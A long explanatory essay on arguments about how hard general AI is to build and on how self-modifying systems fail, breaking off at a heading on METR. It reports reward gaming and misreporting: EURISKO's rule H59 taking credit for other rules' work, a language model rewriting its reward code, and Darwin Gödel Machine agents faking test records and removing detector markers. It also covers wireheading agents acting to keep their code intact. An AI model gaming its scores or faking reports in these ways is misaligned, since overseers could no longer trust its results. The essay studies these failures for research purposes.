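In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from timing alone that intelligence on Earth was a lucky result. People appeared after a large part of the Earth's habitable period had passed, although biology and the lifetime of the Sun have no obvious connection. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than this, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually takes far longer than a planet has, it will tend to appear late on the few planets where it evolves at all. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer, because evolution has to get through one or more "hard steps". *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, his later paper, describes such a step as "against the odds within the allowed time" (2007).

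In the simplest version of his model, intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order. Each has a constant small chance of happening in any year, and the average wait for each, *w*, is much longer than the planet's habitable period, *T*. The chance of completing all of them by time *t* is approximately

*P*(*t*) ≈ (*t*/*w*)ⁿ / *n*!

where *n*! is 1 × 2 × … × *n*. If each step takes on average 100 times as long as the planet has, about one planet in 100 completes a single step in time, and about one in 1.2 trillion completes five.

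Among the planets that succeed, the share that finish by time *t* is *P*(*t*)/*P*(*T*) = (*t*/*T*)ⁿ, which does not depend on the average wait *w*. On these planets the steps are on average evenly spaced, at intervals of *T*/(*n* + 1), with an interval of the same average length between the last step and *T*. With five steps and a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, that means a step about every 0.9 billion years, whether each one was unlikely by a factor of a hundred or a billion. We can therefore use the timing to estimate how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

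The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with locks. Somebody has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, which take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about the attempts that succeed. In a successful attempt, the three hardest locks all take roughly the same time, 0.2 or 0.3 hours, and they would even if one of them took a million years on average.

The model limits how lucky our evolution could have been, even allowing for observer selection. People appeared after about 80% of the Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets that evolve intelligent life would do so that early. With a hundred steps, the figure would be about two in ten billion. We can therefore rule out the possibility that every small improvement in brains was a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom add that, under the model, more than one hard step is very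 unlikely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

But a single hard step may be enough to make general AI very hard to build. Under the hard-steps model, even an extremely unlikely step can happen quickly on a planet where intelligent life evolves. This weakens the inference that human generality was a small addition to an ape's brain, which rests on the short time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. That split was about six million years ago, roughly 1% of the time since the worm that was our last common ancestor with octopuses.

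The evidence for any hard steps at all is now in dispute. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier proposals and finds five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, which fits the model well, but the paper argues that there may have been no hard steps.

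Carter dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he could think of no reason why it would then have appeared so late on Earth. Mills and colleagues suggest that low oxygen was the reason. People need at least 53–59% of the present oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably hold that much until about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, though far less. An evolutionary step towards intelligence might therefore have been quite likely once the atmosphere was suitable, but have come late because the atmosphere changed slowly.

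The candidates also look improbable because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for this. The first success may have taken over the habitat and kept out later ones, or there may have been several successes whose other descendants died out. They give the example of a kind of amoeba that acquired its own photosynthetic bacteria about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would have no fossil evidence that this had happened twice. Human intelligence might likewise look unique because our ancestors displaced other hominins that were developing it.

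Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they don't know whether the rise of oxygen was likely. These questions hardly matter for building AI, because four of the five candidate steps concern cells, bodies and air, none of which a computer needs. Even if those four were so unlikely that only one planet in a trillion completed them, that would not be evidence that AI is hard to build, provided that the last step, from clever animals to people, was not hard.

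Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument survives observer selection, either fully or in a moderately weakened form, depending on which assumption is right. Even at full strength, the argument doesn't predict when general AI will be built. It also compares general intelligence with no intelligence, so it doesn't show how much harder general AI is to build than capable AI. Humans are the only biological evidence on that question.

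### The claim that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For an input of size 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million steps, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, more than any computer could finish. If building general AI were intractable in this sense, bigger machines would help little.

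This is what van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove about learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect examples of what people do in various situations and wants a program that behaves in much the same way. The formal version of her problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, runs:

- **Given:** a limit *K* on the length of the program, and a way of drawing samples from a distribution *D* of situations and behaviours.
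- **Task:** find a program no longer than *K* for an algorithm *A* that, with probability at least *δ*(*n*), satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *n* is the maximum length of its description, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in *s*. If there are 1,000 possible replies to a remark and a person might give any of ten, guessing at random succeeds 1% of the time, and the algorithm has to succeed slightly more often. Both *δ* and *ε* can be very small, as long as they don't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*.

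The proof connects this problem to another, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which gives samples of inputs labeled 0 or 1 and asks which of two cases holds, with a promise that one does. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program predicts them more than negligibly better than a coin toss. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method and most experts believe none exists.

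The argument then proceeds by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, treat its inputs as situations and its labels as behaviours, and run the method on them.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples, repeat the process several times, and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect predictor exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.

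This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. So, van Rooij and colleagues conclude, no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists either.

They make generous assumptions about Dr. Ingenia: her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a suitable program exists. They also grant that human thought is a form of computation. They infer that, because real engineers have none of these guarantees, anything built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests and fails in careful ones.

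They extend the result to whole abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, and to building a mind from parts. If engineers could easily build the parts and easily join them, they could easily build the whole, which the theorem rules out. The extension alone still allows for parts that are easy to build but infeasible to combine. In that case, it would support both the difficulty premise and the idea that general AI goes wrong at assembly.

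The main objection is that *D* stands for two different things. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that *D* begins as the distribution of human behaviour but becomes, in the proof, any distribution from which a fast program can draw samples. Step 2 needs this change because it gives the learning method arbitrary labelled data unrelated to people. A method that learns human behaviour could fail on such data without any contradiction. The proof does show that no fast method learns every learnable-looking pattern, but computer scientists have known something like that since the 1980s.

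To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step still holds, so learning to classify those photographs should also be intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. By the same reasoning, even telling bright pictures from dark ones would be intractable. He compares the mistake to declaring a logic puzzle unsolvable because logic puzzles in general are hard, when each clue in this one involves only two things, which makes it easy to solve.

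Specific problems are often easier because they have structure that a learner can exploit. For example, the networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a design suited to natural images. This is an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others. Similarly, if thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then children learn to behave like people in a feasible time from limited experience, with the help of whatever evolution built into their brains. Finding that built-in structure might still be the hard part. Evolution did find it, so the complexity argument leads to the same question as the evolutionary one, which is whether evolution found it easily or by luck.

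Van Rooij and colleagues expect readers to object that current systems work well, and they reply that engineers mistake better scores for human likeness. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij and colleagues also consider it important that a fast program can sample *D*. He responds that this condition excludes too little. A cryptographic hash function scrambles a message quickly, but nobody could feasibly learn to reverse it from examples. No one has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything similar.

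One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, so some human behaviour is that hard to learn. Guerzhoy answers that the written work would show the intermediate steps, which make learning easier. Hiding those steps would mean choosing the data because nobody could learn from it. The repair would have to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour is interesting in its own right, and computing hash functions mentally, for example, is not a skill an office manager needs.

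Guerzhoy stresses that he has not proved the opposite, and human behaviour may still be very hard to learn. A proof that it is would have to define human behaviour precisely and use its actual structure. Even a repaired theorem might not apply to general AI, which has to complete tasks that people can do but need not do them the way people would. As it stands, the theorem gives no reason to think general AI is harder to build than capable systems, because the same proof would rule out image classifiers that have worked for over a decade.

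### Counting possible minds

The counting argument is much less technical. Of all the programs that would fit on a large computer, almost all do nothing useful, a tiny fraction do something clever, and a far tinier fraction think. Searching for one that thinks should therefore take a very long time.

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, traces this style of reasoning to creationists, who calculate that a working protein is as unlikely to form by chance as a tornado is to assemble a Boeing 747. The calculation wrongly assumes that the whole protein has to appear at once. Although mutation is random, selection isn't, and most things that work resemble other things that work. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could make one by altering the other.

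A combination lock shows how much this matters. Suppose it has 100 dials with ten digits each, which gives 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. If the lock responds only when every dial is right, a burglar has no better method than trying them all. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the burglar needs at most ten tries per dial, or 1,000 altogether, even though there are just as many wrong combinations.

Developers of neural networks get feedback that guides their search. A large network with random settings produces noise, and the chance of finding good settings at random is practically zero. But training repeatedly measures how wrong the network is and changes its settings slightly to reduce the error. Developers then start their next system from the designs and data that worked in the last one. The No Free Lunch theorems show that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible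 problem. Gyges likewise argues that the problems people want to solve are not a random selection from that set.

Gyges also calls the intractability theorem a counting argument, because its authors illustrate it with the roughly 10²⁷⁰ situations that could arise in a fifteen-minute conversation. That misdescribes the proof, which turns one problem into another and does not depend on the count. But both arguments leave out the structure that makes some searches feasible, because they treat the general case as if it were the particular one.

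The reply to the counting argument works only if a smooth path to a workable design exists. Suppose the dials on the lock respond in groups of five, with a click when all five are right. The burglar needs up to 100,000 tries for each of 20 groups, or two million in total, which is slow but possible. With groups of 20, the total rises to 5 × 10²⁰. General AI could resemble either lock, depending on how many things must be right together before a design improves at all. This is why Shulman and Bostrom describe the hard world as one where workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, and the counting argument establishes only that they are rare.

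A search can also make steady progress and still reach a dead end. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an early kind of nervous system that evolves easily and takes over every habitat, but can never develop into a human-level brain. They suggest that engineers could get stuck in the same way, although people are better than evolution at abandoning a design and starting again. Large jumps are also risky, because a working system is a less useful guide to one that differs from it in many ways at once.

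How hard general AI is to build depends a good deal on what produces the click. Developers can easily measure skill at familiar tasks, so they have a clear path to more capable systems, as the success of those systems confirms. Generality is harder to measure. A search guided only by scores on familiar tasks could keep improving something like Chollet's lookup program without ever reaching general AI.

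## How systems that change or reward themselves can break down

A search guided by scores has another weakness when the program can change its own rules, because it may find a rule that raises the score without improving the work. This happened in the early 1980s to EURISKO, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It was one of the first programs to use self-modification, in which a system changes its own code, rules or training. EURISKO was nowhere near general AI, but it broke down in several of the ways that people later predicted for general AI, and the breakdowns were small enough for Lenat to work out what had gone wrong.

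### EURISKO's rules about rules

Lenat's previous program, AM, started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to make a concept more general if it had few examples. AM rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of its new concepts that were good then fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and that it began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat decided that rules written for sets worked poorly for numbers, so his next program would have to improve its rules as well as its concepts.

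EURISKO kept each rule in the same kind of record as any other concept. One entry in the record gave the name of the rule's creator, and another gave its worth, from 0 to 1,000. As Lenat describes it in *EURISKO* (1983), the program worked in a loop:

1. It picked a task and ran the rules that might help, favouring those with higher worth if other things were equal.
2. The rules created or altered concepts. Since rules were concepts too, they could also create or alter other rules.
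3. The program recorded how long everything took and what came of it, and adjusted the worth of the concepts involved.

One of the first rules that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement but could not see why it was rated so highly. He then monitored it and found that whenever the program made a promising new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it was credited for other rules' work without doing any itself.

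Lenat found this sort of cheating particularly hard to prevent. The rules could read and modify all of EURISKO's code, so they could also change any safeguard he put there. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

EURISKO produced many variations on its rules, and one of them, H59, happened to raise its own score through the program's bookkeeping. No plan to deceive was involved. A fault like this therefore doesn't require much intelligence, only a program that generates new rules and lets them affect their own scores.

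A stranger rule in EURISKO was that all machine-made rules were terrible and that the program should delete them. That rule was one of the first the program deleted, which solved the problem. Lenat attributed this to luck, so it is weak evidence for Richard Loosemore's claim that a general AI with a contradictory design would repair itself.

EURISKO also crashed in the ordinary sense. Johnson reports that some "mutant" rules did little except trigger themselves, which put the program into an infinite loop. To guard against this, Lenat had EURISKO record how long each of its functions usually took, so that it could detect when one was running unusually long.

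The program's most ambitious self-modifications, changes to its own control loop, always caused bugs. Lenat had written the loop as ordinary concepts so that the program could improve it, and he blamed the failures on its inadequate grasp of programming and of learning. The program had slightly more success changing smaller parts of its code, such as replacing one test of whether two things are equal with a faster and stricter one. Most of these replacements introduced bugs, though a few helped. The program also discovered a class of basic data items and began overwriting parts of them. This damaged the environment it was running in, and Lenat found it hard to stop.

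Lenat concluded that large programs are in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", in which a random change nearly always breaks something. But he found a partial remedy in breaking the rules into smaller pieces. At first each rule had two blocks of code, one for when to act and one for what to do, and some blocks were over a page long. Lenat divided them into many small entries, each with a narrow purpose, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to three. Changes to pieces of that size often produced useful rules, so EURISKO's fragility depended a good deal on how Lenat had written it.

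EURISKO's best-known success was designing the fleets that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981 and, under new rules, in 1982. But Lenat looked through the program's results after every 12 hours or so of running, removed rules he thought were wrong, and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win, and nobody knows how long EURISKO would have stayed useful without him.

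Much of the evidence also comes from Lenat himself. According to LessWrong's entry on the program, outsiders could not get the code until after he died in 2023, when it turned up in Stanford's archives. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) credits Lenat with returning to AM's problems when most AI researchers left their projects alone after a few examples, but notes that the generation of automated mathematicians that seemed likely to follow AM never appeared.

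### Wireheading and the delusion box

H59 is a primitive case of wireheading, in which a system acts on its own reward signal instead of on what the signal was meant to measure. The word comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever over and over for a pulse of current. H59 arose by accident, but Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), ask whether a highly intelligent agent would choose to wirehead.

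Ring and Orseau's agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience and picks the action with the best expected result. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows what an agent would do if intelligence were no obstacle. Ring and Orseau add a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which changes nothing at first but which the agent can program to alter its observations in any way.

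They then compare four agents, which differ mainly in what they are trying to maximise:

- A **reinforcement-learning agent** maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 for ever.
- A **goal-seeking agent** tries to achieve something as soon as possible, and judges success by what it observes. It has the box show the shortest series of observations that counts as success, if that is quicker than doing the task.
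- A **prediction-seeking agent** is rewarded for predicting its next observation correctly. It has the box produce an easily predictable sequence and ignores the world.
- A **knowledge-seeking agent** tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It has no lasting use for the box, because observations that it wrote itself can't teach it about the world outside.

The reinforcement-learning agent does not even need to be certain that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box, and *r* the average reward it expects if it acts honestly in a world that has one. Using the box is worth at least *P* × 1. Acting honestly is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1, because the best it can hope for in a world with no box is full reward. The first amount exceeds the second when

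*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it will use the box by the time it is about 91% sure. These are upper limits, because every assumption in the calculation favours honest work.

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids this failure only because its goal is about the world behind the observations. That doesn't make it safe or useful, since its only goal is to learn. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" because several of them are not rigorous proofs.

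A wireheaded agent may still act to protect its code. Ring and Orseau then let the world read and rewrite the agent's code. In one simplified case, the code either stays the same or becomes a "simpleton" that receives no reward. The reinforcement-learning agent can give itself full reward as long as its code is intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. It can still observe the world while giving itself full reward, because it needs to change only the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace their other observations too, which keeps them from seeing danger.

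Suppose an agent whose only purpose is to survive takes an action that deletes its code for one step, after which the code returns. Once the agent thinks this is likely enough to happen again, it will never repeat the action, even if the danger has passed. It may then stop exploring for good and never learn things that would have helped it survive.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that wants the roof mended would then gain nothing from a false picture of a mended roof, because its model would still include the hole in the real one. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard argues that an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters long before wireheading became an issue. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot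 himself while trying to dry his hair.

Another objection is that agents trained with rewards do not necessarily pursue them. Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward changes a system during training much as sugar might strengthen a child's habits without becoming the child's aim in life. On this view, the delusion box is a problem for agents that explicitly calculate and maximise future reward, which most trained systems may not do.

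Experiments since then have found deliberate tampering, but it was rare. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious gaming, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials. A trained system can therefore tamper with its reward without specific practice in doing so, although the earlier tasks had rewarded this one for gaming.

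### When a better model has no place for the goal

Hibbard's proposal runs into a problem that Peter de Blanc had described in 2011 in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. If an agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, it is unclear what the goal means once the agent gets a better model that doesn't contain them. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

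His opening example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined or fundamental objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. The breakdown has four steps:

1. The programmers state the goal in the terms of the agent's first model.
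2. The agent finds a more accurate model that lacks those terms.
3. The goal gives no value to any state in the new model, so the agent can't compare its plans.
4. The agent stops, or it translates the goal into the new terms by some method that may not preserve what its programmers meant.

De Blanc works through a much smaller case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. Its goal assigns values to the four states in its old model, but the new model has five.

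His solution is to look for the translation between the two models that best preserves how they work. Suppose the agent is in some place in the new corridor and moves right. It should be able to translate its position into the old model, predict the result of the move there, translate that back, and get roughly the answer that the new model gives. The translation should also work in the other direction and agree about what the agent sees. De Blanc's program started with random translations and adjusted them to reduce the total disagreement. The value of a new state *s* is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

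*U*(new state *s*) = sum over old states *o* of Pr(*o* | *s*) × *U*(*o*)

The best of ten runs matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one. It matched the new middle place to the second and third old places with a probability of about one-half each. The table gives the resulting values for de Blanc's goal and for the goal of standing in the old third place.

| Place in the new corridor | 1 (left end) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (right end) |
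|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old place | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was the third place | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's goal the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The other goal is less clear. In the old corridor, the third place was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new one these are different places, and the translation uses the distance from the right end, which puts the agent in place 4. Programmers who had measured from the left would find it in the wrong place. The agent reasoned correctly, but the original goal never specified which end to measure from.

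De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite list of states, it produced several inferior solutions along the way, and it would take too much computation for large models. He offered it to start discussion of the problem and suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

Defining the goal by observations would avoid the crisis, since the set of possible observations stays the same however the model changes. De Blanc considered and rejected this, because an agent could then manipulate its observations instead of changing the world. Designers therefore face a trade-off between a goal about observations, which gives the agent a reason to use the delusion box, and a goal about the world, which can lose its meaning when the agent learns more.

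An ontological crisis in de Blanc's strict sense remains theoretical. It requires an explicit list of values for states, and developers of language models don't write one. They give the system instructions in ordinary language, which it has to interpret. If the owners of an office told an AI manager to keep the petty cash box full and then stopped using cash, it would probably ask what they wanted or make a sensible guess. This example doesn't show whether its guesses would still be sensible after a much greater change in its understanding.

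### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

An agent with a clear goal might still be unable to approve an improved version of itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) imagine an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action will achieve its goal. They ask whether it could build a successor that follows the same rule, which could build another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor.

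The difficulty arises as follows:

1. The agent does its proofs in a formal system *T*, which contains basic arithmetic and some facts about the world.
2. It considers building a faster successor that will also act only on proofs in *T*.
3. It can't check the successor's actions in advance, since an agent able to foresee all of them would hardly need the successor. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true.
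4. For any statement *φ*, that guarantee has the form "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ*".
5. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system like *T* can prove this sentence only if it can already prove *φ*.

Suppose *φ* is "emptying the bank account will keep the office within its budget". Before the agent approves a new manager, it wants a guarantee that if the manager ever proves *φ*, then *φ* is true. This guarantee doesn't assert that anyone will prove *φ*, but by Löb's theorem, if *T* can prove the guarantee, it can prove *φ* itself. If *T* could prove such a guarantee for every statement, it could prove everything, including contradictions, and its proofs would be worthless. When *φ* is "0 = 1", proving the guarantee amounts to proving that *T* is consistent. Kurt Gödel had already shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

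The agent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let *T*₁ be *T* with the added assumption that everything *T* proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₁₀ can approve one that uses *T*₉, which can approve one that uses *T*₈. After ten generations, the last agent uses plain *T* and can't approve any successor that also uses *T*. It has the same difficulty justifying its own continued operation, since it will still reason in *T* tomorrow.

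The agent would break down quietly, either by rejecting sound improvements or by producing generations that could each prove less than the one before. It might also reject repairs that involved replacing the part of itself that does the proofs.

Researchers have since found several partial answers. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave technical constructions in which the levels do not run down, but said that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle and left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2013) showed that a system can make almost exactly correct statements about its own probabilities, although no consistent system can define truth for its own statements.

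*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) went further, with a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. A reasoner using it learns to trust its later self. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later think a statement at least 90% likely, it now thinks the statement at least about 90% likely. The method needs an enormous amount of computation, and it covers only what a reasoner should believe, which is one part of deciding what to build.

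The simplest reply to the Löbian obstacle is that nobody needs proof. People appoint successors on the strength of references and a trial period, and engineers test new software before they install it. The obstacle is a theorem about agents that require proof, so it shows only that one very cautious design would get stuck. But an agent that relies on tests instead is vulnerable to rules like H59, which do well on the measure without doing the work well.

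In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Ring and Orseau point out that this requirement would not stop an agent from using the delusion box. If utility means the reward the agent observes, the agent can correctly prove that faking the reward will increase its utility.

### Halting

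Turchin and Denkenberger collect scenarios like these in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. Alongside the more familiar scenarios in which an AI pursues a harmful goal, they include cases where an advanced AI halts. They divide the causes of halting into technical glitches and ontological problems, which are problems with how the AI understands the world and its goals.

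EURISKO's self-triggering rules would be a technical cause, as would a change that stopped the control loop from choosing tasks. An agent whose goal no longer refers to anything in its model would be an ontological cause. The Löbian obstacle fits neither category neatly, since the agent would keep running but refuse to change. A wireheaded agent might look as if it had halted because it had stopped doing the work people wanted, but it would still be active on its own behalf.

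Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, so a self-modifying AI can't screen all its changes for infinite loops. In practice a time limit catches most of them, much as EURISKO's records of running times did, and operators can restart an earlier version. Restarting would help only briefly with an ontological problem, because the earlier version, with its old model and goal, would presumably make the same discoveries and halt again.

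A halt in a research program is a nuisance, but many people could die if an AI that ran a country's power supply halted after its operators had forgotten how to run the supply by hand. That risk is why the subject belongs in a list of catastrophes. No one has observed an advanced AI halt for ontological reasons.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

For decades after EURISKO, programs that rewrote their own code were a minor topic. Language models changed this because they can read a program, guess what is wrong with it and write a sensible change. EURISKO could do this only after Lenat had split its code into very small pieces.

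Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's design with tests. Their system begins with one coding agent, consisting of a language model and a program that gives the model tools for reading and editing files. The system then repeats three steps:

1. It chooses an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent looks at records of its failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own program.
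3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in published software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The improvements were the kind a good engineer might make, such as better tools for viewing and editing files, and producing several solutions and choosing the best. They also helped when the researchers substituted other language models. But the agent changed only the tools and instructions around the language model, not the model itself. Companies later scored well above 50% on SWE-bench by training better models, without any agent rewriting itself.

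The archive is a large part of why the process didn't collapse. EURISKO altered the only copy of itself, so a bad change could damage everything that followed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine a bad change usually produces one useless descendant, and the search goes back to another branch. The researchers also ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits. (Large models can collapse during reinforcement learning too, but there the training procedure makes the changes and the model does not choose them.)

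The system still reproduced EURISKO's most famous fault. Some agents falsely reported that they had tested their code and wrote fake records of the results. They later took those records as evidence that the code worked. Zhang and colleagues then had the system try to reduce such false reports, and scored it with a detector that looked for markers showing when an agent had really used a tool. One agent removed the markers, against its instructions, and got a perfect score because the detector had nothing to find.

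Like H59, this agent raised its score by interfering with the records the score was based on. The remedy would also be much the same as Lenat's, which was to put the scoring where the program could not change it. The problem still occurred more than forty years later in a far more capable program, though the researchers could trace every change through the archive and see where the cheating began.

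In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2025) identified a less obvious weakness in choosing agents by their test scores: a high-scoring agent may produce worse descendants than a mediocre one. They therefore ranked each agent by how well all its descendants performed, and got better coding agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, using less computing time. Their result supports the concern that a search guided by current skill can neglect changes that would help later.

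Self-triggering loops, self-inflicted bugs and interference with scores have all happened in working programs. Ontological crises and the Löbian obstacle have not, and the recent agents could hardly have shown them, because researchers supply their goals as scores from outside and the agents accept changes on the evidence of tests. Their good record is encouraging about the faults they could have had, but it is not evidence about an AI that had to keep its own goals as its understanding of the world changed. Such an AI might also lack the protection of an archive. A coding agent that goes wrong in an isolated copy can be thrown away, but an AI office manager that goes wrong will already have acted in the world, for example by paying bills.

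## How small errors end long tasks

A system that never changes its own code can still fail at a long job by making too many small mistakes. An AI office manager may handle each bill and email well, but handle so many that something goes badly wrong before the end of the month.

Suppose a job has *n* steps, the system gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the job. Then

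*P*(success) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ

| Chance of getting each step right | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time fails nearly two-thirds of 100-step jobs and completes about one 1,000-step job in 23,000. At 99.9% it completes more than a third of the 1,000-step jobs, although a test of single steps would hardly distinguish the two systems. Success and failure are equally likely at ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right. That is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so each of Karpathy's "nines" lets a system complete jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

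The arithmetic explains why a skilled system can still often fail at long tasks, and why a small improvement in skill can make it much more reliable. But the calculation assumes that every mistake ends the task and that mistakes are independent, and both assumptions are often wrong.

### The constant-hazard model

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a person would need to do it. He then assumes a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of task length that a run fails, given that it has not failed yet. If it has the same value *λ* throughout, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

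*S*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and it gives each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The length at which it succeeds with probability *q* is −ln(*q*)/*λ*. Dividing the length for 80% by the length for 50% cancels the hazard rate:

*t*₈₀ / *t*₅₀ = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

The 80% horizon should therefore be just under a third of the 50% horizon for any agent. (If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each stretch of a task, its chance of completing three in a row is 0.8³, or 51%.) An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, 90% of the time on nine-minute tasks, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 52 seconds. It would succeed on eight-hour tasks 0.4% of the time.

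The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by carrying on. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord found that the constant-hazard model fitted published results for AI agents about as well as a more complicated curve did. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would be 0.4%, but it was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) People may be better at correcting earlier errors. Ord also noted that the human results combine people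 of different ability, which would make the success rate fall more slowly even if each person had a constant hazard.

### How METR measures a time horizon

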